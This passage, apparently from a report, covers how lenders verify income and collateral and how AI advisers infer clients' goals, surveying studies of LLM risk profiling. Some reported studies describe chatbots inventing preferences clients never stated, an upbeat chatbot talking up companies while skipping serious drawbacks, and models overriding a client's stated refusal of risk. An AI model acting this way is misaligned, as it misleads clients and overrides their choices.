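The underwriter finds the payroll department's phone number on the employer's website. With the applicant's consent, she calls to ask what he earns and where the company sends his pay. Payroll tells her that he earns $5,000 a month and that all his net pay, $4,150, goes to one account.

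This contradicts the payslip and the explanation. She should still ask the applicant about it, because payroll staff can open the wrong record or miss a recent rise. If they had reported $6,000 and two deposits, the call would have cleared him. The savings bank's records could also have settled the matter by showing whether the employer sent $650 there each month.

A lender can get some of these records without asking the applicant for documents. With open banking, the applicant logs in to the bank and agrees to share account data, which the bank then sends directly to the lender, so he has no opportunity to edit it. US lenders can also get a transcript of an applicant's tax records from the Internal Revenue Service if he consents. In this example, the transcript would show wages of about $60,000 for last year instead of $72,000, assuming his salary hasn't changed.

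Issuer-supplied data also has gaps. The lender sees only the accounts that the customer chooses to connect, and a tax transcript may be too old to include a new job. A real deposit doesn't prove that the sender is an employer. The case for using such data is that it removes the opportunity to forge, rather than any measured detection rate. Sometimes the reviewer's own company already has the best record. An accounts team that receives a screenshot of a customer's payment can check its own bank account for the money.

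### When the borrower runs the confirmation

The call to payroll would have been worthless if the underwriter had used a number printed on the payslip and a friend of the applicant had answered. The private lender HPS Investment Partners, which BlackRock bought in July 2025, says something similar happened to it on a much larger scale.

From 2020, HPS lent to telecom companies tied to the entrepreneur Bankim Brahmbhatt. The collateral was receivables, or unpaid customer invoices. According to a report cited by Reuters, the loans totaled $430 million and BNP Paribas funded about half.

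HPS hired the accounting firm CBIZ to audit the collateral each year. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, *How fake invoices duped BlackRock Unit into a $400 million loan*, CBIZ had an executive at one of Brahmbhatt's companies email the customers to confirm what they owed and copy the auditors. The auditors could read the replies, but the borrower's executive controlled where the requests went.

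HPS first asked for the emails behind the confirmations in the summer of 2025. An analyst noticed that one sender's domain didn't match the customer's website, and HPS then found the same problem repeatedly. One domain was belgacomics.com, while the Belgian telecom company BICS uses bics.com. HPS's lawyers contacted the real companies, and BICS replied that it didn't own the domain and had nothing to do with the emails.

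In *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud*, Nicholson reports that the lenders allege in their New York complaint that "many, if not all" of the receivables didn't exist, that emails from imitation domains confirmed more than $26 million of them, and that some contracts had false signatures. NDTV, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the lenders' investigators concluded that every customer email used to verify invoices over two years was fraudulent.

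Brahmbhatt disputes the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (November 2025) reported that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into his companies, but none of this coverage describes criminal charges against him or a court finding of fraud. BICS's reply is strong evidence that the emails sent in its name were fake, though it doesn't identify who sent them. The coverage doesn't mention AI, and registering a similar domain and sending email from it doesn't require AI. The confirmation failed because the borrower's side controlled the channel.

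Global Trade Review's *BroadRiver accuses UAE trader, brokers of receivables finance fraud* describes a lawsuit with a similar allegation. BroadRiver, which bought receivables, says that some of the email addresses behind its documents didn't belong to the supposed buyers' real domains. Anyone can compare a sender's domain with the company's website in seconds, but it is safer for the lender or auditor to find the contact and send the request. International auditing standards require auditors of financial statements to keep control of confirmation requests, but those rules may not cover a lender's separate review of collateral.

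A fund run by Jefferies contacted its borrowers' supposed customers directly, but only after the borrowers had begun to miss repayments. The Business Times' *Jefferies-run fund alleges ‘industrial-scale’ fraud* reports that in February 2026 the fund called the general counsel of Glencore, a supposed customer of the iron ore traders Radiant World and Sapphire Minmetals. According to the fund's lawyer, Glencore and another trading company, Vitol, provided evidence that sales documents were false and said they owed the fund nothing. Radiant World and Sapphire Minmetals, which deny wrongdoing, owed the fund more than $610 million by the time of the court filing.

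The fund's lawyer also alleges that the traders repeatedly tried to stop the fund from contacting customers. An honest borrower might object too, because it may not want customers to know that it borrows against their invoices. A lender can avoid that dispute by getting the right to contact customers before it pays out the loan.

A customer can truthfully confirm that it owes $1 million on an invoice without knowing that the seller has pledged the same invoice to three lenders. Forensic Risk Alliance's *The Forensic Anatomy Of Private Credit Disputes* (2026) explains that investigators may need to match individual invoices across all of a borrower's loans to establish who has a claim on them. The consultancy cites the car lender Tricolor. Prosecutors allege that Tricolor's former executives pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when the genuine assets were worth a fraction of that, partly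 by pledging the same car loans more than once.

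## How does an advice system arrive at the wrong objective for a client?

No institution can confirm what a client wants the way an employer can confirm her salary or a bank can confirm her balance. An advice system has to infer it from her answers to a questionnaire, from conversation, or from what she has already done with her money. Any of these can lead to the wrong objective, even if the client is honest and the software works as designed.

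### Answers to a fixed list of questions

Robo-advisers mostly rely on online questionnaires. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes the one used by Wealthfront, an early American robo-adviser. It asked clients how they would react to a large loss and whether they cared more about gains or losses, or about both equally. Wealthfront combined the answers with facts such as years to retirement.

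A questionnaire's main weakness is that the firm chooses the questions before it knows the client. This is how the firm missed the 58-year-old's plan for her daughter's flat.

A total score can also hide a fact that the form did collect. Suppose a form has four questions worth up to five points each. A client scores 5 for her attitude to losses, 5 for experience, 4 for income and 1 because she needs the money within two years. Her total of 15 out of 20 puts her in a growth portfolio, although the last answer alone should have ruled it out.

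Different questionnaires can also give different results for the same person. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment by Yook and Everett in which investors' scores on six standard questionnaires were only weakly correlated. They also cite evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical questions than they do with real money. Firms also differ in what they ask. In 2019 Betterment, a rival of Wealthfront, chose a portfolio based on a client's age, income and goals but not her attitude to risk.

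### Remarks in a conversation

In a conversation, the client can bring up the flat herself. The system then has to decide how much each remark matters and what to assume about everything she leaves out.

Hens and Nordlie (2024), in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, tested two chatbots from 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, on ten short descriptions written as if by clients. In one, a 23-year-old engineering student with 50,000 Swiss francs wanted to start a company after his master's degree. Bard said he had a "stable income" and was willing to buy cryptocurrencies, though he had mentioned neither. Both chatbots also seem to have assumed from his age that he could invest for a long time, although he would need the money when he graduated.

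These assumptions would suit many 23-year-old students, so an adviser who skims the summary could easily accept them. Chatbots can also misread what a client does tell them. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) cites an experiment in which this undermined the advice.

### Working backwards from a portfolio

A client's past behaviour seems like better evidence, because she has risked her own money. To infer her objective from that behaviour, a system needs a theory of how people choose portfolios.

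The textbook version assumes that a client divides her money between shares and a safe asset, such as a savings account. Let w be the proportion in shares, m the return she expects from shares above the safe rate, and s their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly returns. A is her risk aversion, which is higher for people who dislike risk more. The theory assumes that she chooses w to make this as large as possible:

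m × w − (A / 2) × s² × w²

The part before the minus sign is the extra return she expects, and the part after it is a penalty for risk. The penalty grows with the square of her holding, so at some point buying more shares makes her worse off. That happens where the slope, m − A × s² × w, reaches zero, which gives

w = m / (A s²)

An adviser who knows a client's risk aversion, A, can use this rule to choose a portfolio. A system that has only the portfolio can solve the rule for A, which gives A = m / (w s²). With m at 5% and s at 18%, the estimated risk aversion of a client who holds 40% in shares is 0.05 / (0.4 × 0.0324), or about 3.9. For a client who holds 80%, the estimate is about 1.9, so the system rates her as half as risk-averse.

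But the client with 80% may have inherited the shares from her father and never decided whether to keep them. According to the WU Executive Academy, a business school in Vienna, people who were asked to imagine inheriting a portfolio in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) tended to leave it as it was. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication with American participants, found the same tendency for investment portfolios.

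She may also have chosen a safer portfolio years ago and ignored it since. The WU Executive Academy cites research by Ameriks and Zeldes, who found investors still holding the portfolios they had put together nine years earlier. Someone who puts two-thirds of her money into shares and never adjusts the mix will have 80% in shares once the shares double in value relative to her other investments.

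The client with 40% in shares may be saving for a house. Suppose she has $200,000 and keeps $100,000 in a savings account for the deposit. Her $80,000 of shares is 40% of the total but 80% of her long-term money, which implies a risk aversion of 1.9. She may therefore be as comfortable with risk as the formula estimates the other client to be. The other client inherited her shares and may be much more cautious. If the market fell by 40%, a client with 80% in shares would lose 32% of her savings, twice as much as a client with 40%.

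The formula also can't separate a client's tolerance for risk from her optimism about shares, because her portfolio alone doesn't show what return she expects. For the client with 40% in shares, risk aversion is 2.3 if she expects shares to beat savings by 3% a year and 5.4 if she expects 7%.

Researchers who use this approach state the assumptions it needs. Alsabah and colleagues designed a robo-adviser that occasionally asks the client to pick a portfolio and learns from her choices. They assume that each portfolio corresponds to exactly one level of risk aversion and that the client's mistakes average out. They also warn that a single choice may not reflect her true risk aversion. More choices would help if she sometimes picked badly in a panic. But if she were saving for a house, every choice might lead the system to the same wrong estimate until she bought it.

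*Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) applies a similar method to 18 months of daily portfolios from a robo-adviser and ten years of holdings from seven mutual funds. The paper proposes using it for individual investors too. That would be harder because many individuals, unlike fund managers, go years without making an investment decision that the method could learn from.

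### One answer that outweighs the rest

The formula doesn't include the client's age, her income or the date she needs the money. A language model can consider all three, but Ross and Lo found that the models they tested often gave them little weight.

Ross and Lo created 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, stated risk tolerance, investment timeline and other traits. They varied these traits almost independently. Older clients weren't richer on average, for example, so the effect of age wouldn't be confused with that of wealth. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as share funds, government bonds and savings accounts, and explained their choices.

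To reconstruct the rule behind these choices, the researchers trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict how much a language model would put into each type of asset. They checked its predictions on clients left out of its training, because a surrogate that predicts badly reveals little about the rule. They then measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions, as a share of the total, and combined the shares into a measure of concentration:

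FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here each s is one fact's share of the weight. Ten equally important facts would give a concentration of 0.1, and a single fact that decided everything would give 1. The concentration for GPT-4o's allocation to stocks was 0.78, almost entirely because of stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo call it "heuristic collapse" when a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. The table shows risk tolerance's share of the weight in each model, with and without an instruction to search the web first.

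| Weight of stated risk tolerance | Shares, no search | Shares, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

It can be reasonable for a model to give one client characteristic most of the weight. In GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, 84% of the weight was on whether the client was saving for education, which is sensible because the menu included a college savings plan. Fieberg and colleagues, whom Ross and Lo cite, also found that models follow stated risk tolerance, and considered this broadly appropriate. The textbook formula gives that view some support, because if all clients expect the same from the market, risk aversion is the only thing in the formula that differs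 between them.

Ross and Lo object that suitable advice must also reflect risk capacity, yet a client's income, timeline and need for ready cash had little influence on most allocations. A client who is willing to take risks but needs her money soon can therefore end up with a portfolio full of shares. GPT-5.4, the newest and largest model, weighted client characteristics more evenly, and its cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets.

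The percentages depend partly on the fictional clients. Because each client's facts varied independently, the set could include a 75-year-old who planned to invest for more than 30 years. Models may treat more typical clients differently. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the test with profiles drawn from real household data.

Web search improved diversification in all four models. It also cut the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocation from 82% to 42%. The effect on shares was mixed. The paper reports that GPT-4o's concentration for shares rose by 16% with search, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 88.2% to 80.8% in its table. The three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios after searching, perhaps because the searches led them to the same popular products.

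An adviser is unlikely to notice heuristic collapse in a single recommendation, because the explanation may mention the client's age and income even if changing either would hardly alter the portfolio.

### The same client, three models

Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, found that the investment timeline had a much larger effect in a conjoint experiment, which changes many details of a description at once and uses statistics to separate their effects. In May 2026 they gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 another 1,000 fictional clients, each with $200,000 to invest. The models had to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Each model assessed every client five times and gave the same answer each time for 83% to 92% of clients, depending on the model.

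Risk tolerance influenced the choice most in all three models, followed by the time horizon. The client's goal, income and age had much smaller but still clear effects. The horizon may have counted for more than in Ross and Lo's tests because the models were newer or the task was simpler. The prompt also listed each portfolio's worst historical loss, which may have drawn attention to the danger of investing for a short period. Neither study tested these explanations.

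The next table shows how changing one detail affected the odds of a riskier portfolio when everything else stayed the same. A figure below 1 means the change made the advice more cautious.

| Change in the client's profile | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving for a house deposit instead of retirement | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Saving for education instead of retirement | 0.31 | 0.18 | 2.95 |
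| Income of $300,000 instead of $50,000 | 10.00 | 5.16 | 2.84 |
| Aged 62 instead of 28 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| A woman's name instead of a man's | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| A Black, Hispanic or Asian name instead of a White one | 0.72 to 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.95 to 1.09 |

If a retirement saver had a 50% chance of getting a riskier portfolio, the same client saving for a house deposit would have a chance of about 7% with GPT 5.5 and almost 40% with Claude. Claude recommended more risk for education than for retirement, while GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended less. Claude recommended the most cautious portfolio for 28% of clients, compared with 49% for GPT 5.5 and 47% for Gemini. All three models gave the same advice to 73% of clients, so for roughly one client in four, the advice depended on which model the firm used.

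The evidence that demographic cues affect advice is weaker. Gemini gave somewhat more cautious advice to clients with non-White names, and Claude gave somewhat riskier advice to women. Gemini had about a 37% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio to one borderline client, a 45-year-old White man, and a 27% to 29% chance when only the ethnicity implied by his name changed. GPT 5.5 showed neither effect clearly, though the test could have missed small effects.

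These two results may be less certain than they appear. Each model's tests counted 5,000 recommendations, but these were five nearly identical answers about each of 1,000 clients, which makes chance findings look more reliable than they are. The preprint of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, posted before four of the five rounds, reported no significant effect of gender or ethnicity. When Agliata and Hasso ran Gemini once more with its randomness turned down, the ethnicity effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. They also warn that demographic cues might matter more in an ordinary conversation, where the client gives fewer financial facts.

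The prompts stated every client's goal and horizon, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have discovered the 58-year-old's plan for the flat. It also provides little evidence about risk capacity, because every client had the same sum to invest and the profiles didn't include debts or other savings.

### Bankers who disagree about the same client

Human advisers don't provide a single right answer to compare these chatbots with. Hens and Nordlie also had scores from bankers at one Swiss bank, who rated the same ten clients' ability to take risk from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Between 47 and 49 bankers scored each client, and each chatbot scored each client 16 times over several weeks in late 2023. Both chatbots are now old, and the University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) notes that Bard has since become Gemini.

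For half of the clients, the researchers found no significant difference between the chatbots' scores and the bankers'. The bankers' scores differed from one another much more than either chatbot's scores did when it was asked repeatedly. For two clients, the bankers' scores covered the whole range from 1 to 5. One was a 24-year-old student who had inherited 350,000 francs. She wanted to keep most of the money safe for three years, pay her rent from it, and invest for the long term so that she could afford to have children. Hens and Nordlie convert a score of 1 into a portfolio with no shares and a score of 5 into one with only shares, so her portfolio could have been either, depending on which banker she met.

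They then estimated how much a wrong score costs the client. They took the bankers' average score as correct, used the formula to work out the risk aversion it implied, and calculated how much worse off the client would be with the chatbot's portfolio. The median loss was equivalent to a return of 0.11% a year for ChatGPT and 0.12% for Bard, which is small compared with the 1% that Swiss private banks typically charge for advice. But in one case Bard's score led to a loss of 3.12%.

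The bankers disagreed about the engineering student, whom they gave an average score of 3.2. By the same calculation, a banker who gave him a 1 would have cost him about 1.4% a year, and one who gave him a 5 about 0.9%, both several times the chatbots' median loss. These estimates depend on the average being right, and the 48 bankers could share a mistake because they work for the same employer.

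Advisers' own investment preferences may explain some of the disagreement. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) surveyed 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe and found that those with more shares in their own portfolios also reported more in their clients'. This could happen because clients choose advisers who think as they do. But when the advisers judged the same ten fictional clients, those who took more risk with their own money were still more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios.

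ChatGPT and Gemini recommended less risk than the advisers did for the same fictional clients. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the riskiest, the advisers' recommendations averaged 3.68. When the models received no information about the advisers, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower. Baeckström and Matkovskyy treat this caution as a drawback, because safer portfolios grow more slowly over decades. Whether it harms a client depends on what she wanted, and these clients were fictional, so nobody could ask them.

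### Clients who want incompatible things

Some of this disagreement may come from the clients themselves. In *High-Stakes Personalization*, Sawant (2026) argues that investors' preferences change over time and contradict one another, so there may be no fixed objective for a system to find. His example is an investor who has a rule against buying more of a sharply falling share but repeatedly breaks it in turbulent markets. A system that learns only from her rule will ignore what she does, while one that learns only from her trades may help her break a rule she made to protect herself. Sawant proposes recording both and showing her the conflict. He built InvestMate, an AI system that records why a user bought each investment and warns the user about later actions that go against those reasons.

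Attitudes to risk also change with the market. Alsabah and colleagues report that Betterment's clients tended to take more risk after shares had done well. Ross and Lo note that people often answer the same question about risk differently when asked again. A client might hold 40% in shares after a crash and 80% after a boom. The formula would put her risk aversion at 3.9 and then at 1.9, with no obvious reason to treat either figure as the real one.

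Alsabah and colleagues deal with this by giving the client a separate level of risk aversion for each state of the market. Within each state, they assume she has one true level, which the system can learn, and treat choices that depart from it as mistakes. Sawant doubts that such a true level exists. Portfolio data alone can't easily settle the question, because a mistake and a change of mind may produce the same trade. Sawant's evidence is also thin, since he describes a system he built and reports no controlled experiment.

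If Sawant is right, some of an adviser's decisions have no correct answer to compare them with. Suppose a client would be equally content with anything from 40% to 70% in shares. Whether the adviser approves or questions a recommendation of 60%, there is no error to miss or catch, so the decision doesn't belong in a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Other errors are clear even if a client's feelings change, such as putting the 58-year-old's money for the flat into shares. Goals-based investing, which gives each goal its own portfolio, would keep that money in savings and invest the rest for growth. Her answer of "growth" on the questionnaire may have been true of part of her money. The software would still need to know how much she means to give her daughter, which she may not have decided.

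## Do advisers and clients notice a wrong objective, and how could they?

The 58-year-old client's adviser has little reason to object to the software's portfolio. The funds are cheap and diversified, the explanation matches the client's questionnaire, and she likes the idea of growth. But the file doesn't mention that she wants to help her daughter buy a flat.

Clients also leave out a lot when they write to a chatbot. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 950 American adults to write prompts seeking financial advice. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third gave a dollar amount. Just 6% mentioned a need for ready cash. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the subject in 84% of its replies, mostly because it tends to recommend an emergency fund. That is sensible advice for most people, but it doesn't provide for a client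 who needs cash to buy a flat.

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, found that each model they tested had its own default attitude to risk. GPT's was moderately aggressive and varied the most, while Llama's was more cautious. If a client doesn't state a risk preference, the model may use its default, and an adviser can't tell from the recommendation that the preference didn't come from the client.

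The client's own approval is weak evidence as well, because it depends partly on how the advice is written. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults advice on imaginary financial decisions, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The recommendation was the same in every style, but the style affected how people judged the message and its safety. Participants liked the planner's style best even when the advice had no label identifying its author.

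### Clients who liked the wrong advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether clients notice a wrong objective. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor and then played that investor in a conversation with a chatbot. The story implied three preferences, such as regular dividends or a particular industry, without listing them. The researchers counted how many of the three the chatbot recorded correctly, and had a human financial expert conduct the same interview with other participants.

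| Investor the participant played | Human expert | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Growth investor interested in health care | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious investor seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking investor seeking undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the chatbots learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. The expert's lead is less certain than it looks, because the expert interviewed only three people per profile and each of the expert's scores is seven or eight correct preferences out of nine.

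The third profile may have been hard because of its vocabulary rather than the investor's appetite for risk. This investor wanted "value" shares, which look cheap for what the company earns or owns, in cyclical industries, whose profits rise and fall with the economy. Some participants confused value shares with growth shares, or cyclical industries with steady ones. The chatbots also invented preferences, sometimes contradicting what the participant had said, and did so more often when the participant sounded unsure or gave contradictory answers. An investor might, for example, ask for non-cyclical shares in companies that sell non-essential goods, which is a cyclical industry. An interviewer who notices this can ask which part the client meant.

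Participants then discussed four companies with the chatbot and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. Participants averaged 0.11 with a chatbot that knew nothing about their investor and 0.31 with one that used the recorded preferences. The average was 0.48 when the chatbot had recorded at least two of the three preferences correctly. Participants whose chatbot had recorded fewer than two correctly averaged −0.23, so they tended to prefer the companies that suited their investor least. There were only seven or eight of them, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

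Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two chatbots. They rated the one with no information about them 5.76 out of 7 for understanding their needs, and the personalised one 5.72. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report separate ratings from the people whose preferences the personalised chatbot got wrong, but the published averages imply that about eight such people gave it roughly 5.3 for understanding and 5.4 for satisfaction. The others gave it 5.9 and 5.8. Some of the eight may have sensed a problem, but on average they were still fairly satisfied.

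A second group of participants talked to either a cheerful, extroverted chatbot or a conscientious one that used more negative and uncertain language. Those who talked to the extroverted one ranked the companies less well (0.12 against 0.26) but were more willing to use it again (5.46 against 4.89). The paper doesn't report whether the difference in rankings is statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that people trust worse advisers more. However, the extroverted chatbot talked up the companies and skipped over serious drawbacks, which is a plausible explanation for the result.

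The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in late 2024, and current systems probably make fewer of these errors. The use of role play is a more important limitation. Someone playing a cautious saver has no rent to pay and no daughter waiting for a flat, so she lacks the knowledge that might alert a real client to a wrong objective. But a real client may understand her own wishes less clearly than a 200-word story describes them.

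### Nobody has counted what advisers catch

These participants were all playing clients. Ross and Lo examined models' recommendations, and Hens and Nordlie compared chatbots' risk scores with bankers'. None of these studies tested professional advisers on a mix of proposals with right and wrong objectives, so they don't show how often advisers catch a wrong objective or mistakenly flag a right one.

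Advisers' accounts of their own work are only anecdotal. In InvestmentNews' *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (2026), the president of Mission Wealth, a Californian advice firm, describes clients who asked an AI tool whether they could afford to retire and got a yes. In one case, the firm's planning software showed that the client would run out of money. The adviser caught a bad forecast rather than a wrong goal, and the firm has an obvious interest in telling the story. Its advisers also ask clients which prompts they used, a habit worth copying because it shows what clients told the chatbot and what they left out.

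A proper test would begin with long interviews in which real clients explain their plans. Researchers would then give advisers proposals for these clients, some with the objective altered, and let only half of the advisers talk to the client. If the advisers who could talk to the client caught many more errors, the main obstacle would be lack of access to the client rather than inattention.

### The same person, asked twice

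Advice systems depend heavily on what clients say about risk, and people often change their answers. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026), an audit by four independent researchers, reports that 41% of 3,712 respondents chose a different statement the second time.

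The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models from five companies and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets to hold in shares. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. The recommended percentage moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the swing came from the change in the answer and not from randomness in the model.

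Some clients really had changed their minds, especially since a financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But answers shifted about as much, by 11 to 18 points, among 171 people in Switzerland and Germany who answered a similar question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

How far should advice move when the answer changes? Bakshi and colleagues estimate this with a formula from classical test theory, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus random error:

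λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the answer's reliability, measured by the correlation between a person's two answers, and R² is the share of variation in answers predicted by facts such as age and income. λ is how far an adviser should move the estimate of a client's attitude when her answer moves by one level. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or only about a third of a level.

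By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. This conclusion is less certain than the swings themselves, because it assumes that every change of answer is an error and that a model told to regard the answer as very reliable responds as it would to a client's true attitude. If the real reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly match the formula.

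### A warning, more questions, or one good question

Bakshi and colleagues tried three ways to make the advice more consistent. One was to add a sentence to the prompt warning that people often change their answer. This reduced the swing by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models, but the models then relied more on age and moved cautious clients towards a standard portfolio. For clients who had refused all financial risk, the models recommended an average of 22% in shares instead of 4%.

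The researchers also gave the models each client's answers to three extra questions about specific investments, such as a growth fund. The swing shrank for most models, but so did the differences between clients, and the advice became more cautious overall. A better set of questions might work. In theory, averaging three equally good questions about the same attitude would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73 (3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47)), but the researchers didn't test this.

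The last remedy was to ask the client. For 200 of the households, the researchers wrote a script in which the client's latest answer differed by one level from her previous one. The adviser asked whether she had changed her mind on purpose, misunderstood the question or was uncertain. In one version she replied that she had picked the wrong statement, and in another that the change was deliberate. The table shows how far the recommended holding of shares moved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

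| | Client had made a mistake | Client had changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Model advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Model advises after the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Model advises after the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Ideally, the middle column would be zero and the last column would be large. The warning roughly halved both numbers, because the answer alone doesn't show which kind of client the model has. The question separated the two kinds of client almost perfectly.

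This was a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients knew exactly what they wanted and said so. None of them gave the third possible reply, that they weren't sure, but real clients may well give it. The firm also needs an earlier answer to compare with the new one. The question wouldn't have helped the 58-year-old, who would probably tick "growth" both times.

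### Whose mistake is it to correct?

Steadier advice can serve the client worse. If a woman says she will take no financial risk and the system still puts 22% of her money in shares, it has either corrected a careless answer or ignored what she meant. Bakshi and colleagues argue that one answer isn't enough to tell which, and that it is up to the client to say how much risk she is willing to take. If an adviser thinks a client's age predicts her attitude to risk better than her own answer does, the adviser should at least tell her.

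Risk capacity is different because it depends on facts an adviser can check. An adviser can accept that a client is bold and still tell her that she can't afford to lose the money she needs for a flat. It is harder to justify pushing a cautious client to take more risk, because she may be able to afford losses easily and still prefer to avoid them. The adviser can show her what inflation might do to her savings over twenty years and then leave the choice to her.

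### From "growth" to the flat

These studies tested whether the clarifying question helps advisers catch a wrong objective, but they did not test the other checks below. Those checks are inferred from errors that researchers have found in the systems.

Suppose the 58-year-old has $200,000 in savings, and the software recommends putting 80% of it in shares. Her adviser first asks the system to state the client's objective in one sentence, with the evidence for each part. The answer is that she wants growth for fifteen years and plans no withdrawals. The evidence for growth is her ticked box, and the fifteen years are an estimate from her age. The form had no question about withdrawals, so that part is an assumption the adviser needs to check.

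The adviser then checks the sentence with the client. "Is this right?" invites a polite yes, so she asks what the client expects to spend the money on in the next five years. The client mentions the flat. She wants to give her daughter between $120,000 and $150,000 in two years, but hasn't decided how much. The adviser also asks whether the purchase could wait if markets fell, because a flexible date would allow more risk. The client says it couldn't.

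The adviser can now test the portfolio against a need for money by a specific date. If shares fell by 40% and the rest held its value, the $200,000 would shrink to $136,000. That would be $14,000 too little to cover the larger gift, and nothing would be left for the client.

Before relying on the software again, the adviser changes one fact that should affect the recommendation and one that shouldn't. She first adds that the client needs $150,000 in two years, which should sharply reduce the recommended holding of shares. If the holding only drops from 80% to 77%, the system is barely using the date. The drop may even be random, given how much some models' answers vary when the prompt stays the same. She then replaces the daughter with a son, which should change nothing. Because a single recommendation rarely reveals heuristic collapse, the firm should repeat the test on many client files.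 The test shows only whether the system uses a date it is given, so a system can pass and still be wrong about a client whom nobody asked for one.

The adviser uses the larger figure until the client decides, and sets aside $150,000 in savings or in bonds that mature before the purchase. The client spends $4,000 a month, so another $24,000 covers six months without pay. That leaves $26,000 to invest for growth. If 80% of that goes into shares, she has $20,800 in shares, about 10% of her savings instead of 80%. A 40% fall in shares would cost her $8,320 and would not affect the money for the flat. If she later settles on $120,000, she can invest the other $30,000 for growth too.

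### Reading the objective back from the plan

The adviser can also ask what kind of person would want a plan like this. Life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of saving, assumes that people prefer fairly steady spending throughout their lives, so they save in good years and draw on their savings after losing a job or retiring. They also spread their investments widely and rebalance (buy and sell to restore their chosen mix after prices shift it).

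Choukhmane and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's advice against this theory. They simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from age 22, using prompts that their survey respondents wrote. The advice did well on diversification and savings buffers, and less well on the rest.

| What the adviser looks at | What GPT-5.2's advice led to | What to ask about the client |
|---|---|---|
| Spending after a job loss | Fell by about half, as income did, even for people with enough savings | What are her savings for, if not this? |
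| Withdrawals in retirement | More than 98% were at or below 4% of savings a year | Does she want to leave money to someone? |
| Diversification | Mostly broad share funds, with little in individual companies or cryptocurrency | Does she already own shares in her employer? |
| Rebalancing | Almost none, so rising share prices made portfolios riskier | At what point does the plan say to sell? |

The researchers also calculated that the advice would best suit someone who values next year's spending about 3% more than this year's. Few clients would recognise that preference as their own. Respondents rarely mentioned wanting to leave an inheritance, which might otherwise explain the advice. The model may also have set high targets because people tend to save less than advisers suggest.

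A plan that fails one of these tests isn't necessarily wrong. A retired client who withdraws 2% a year may be depriving herself for no reason, or she may want to leave the money to her children, and she can tell her adviser which. The theory also doesn't account for goals such as helping a daughter buy a flat unless someone adds them.

Some of the failures depend on how the adviser writes the prompt. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the survey respondents' prompts with a structured one that gave the person's full finances and asked for life-cycle planning, spending became steadier and the fixed withdrawal rule had less influence, but rebalancing didn't improve. So the adviser has to write that part of the 58-year-old's plan herself, for example by agreeing to sell some shares whenever they exceed 85% of the money set aside for growth.

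## Why do trained reviewers pass wrong outputs, and what makes review better?

Some reviewers pass a wrong output even when the evidence against it is on the screen in front of them. Researchers have found several reasons for this, mostly outside finance, by studying doctors, recruiters and people doing paid online tasks.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

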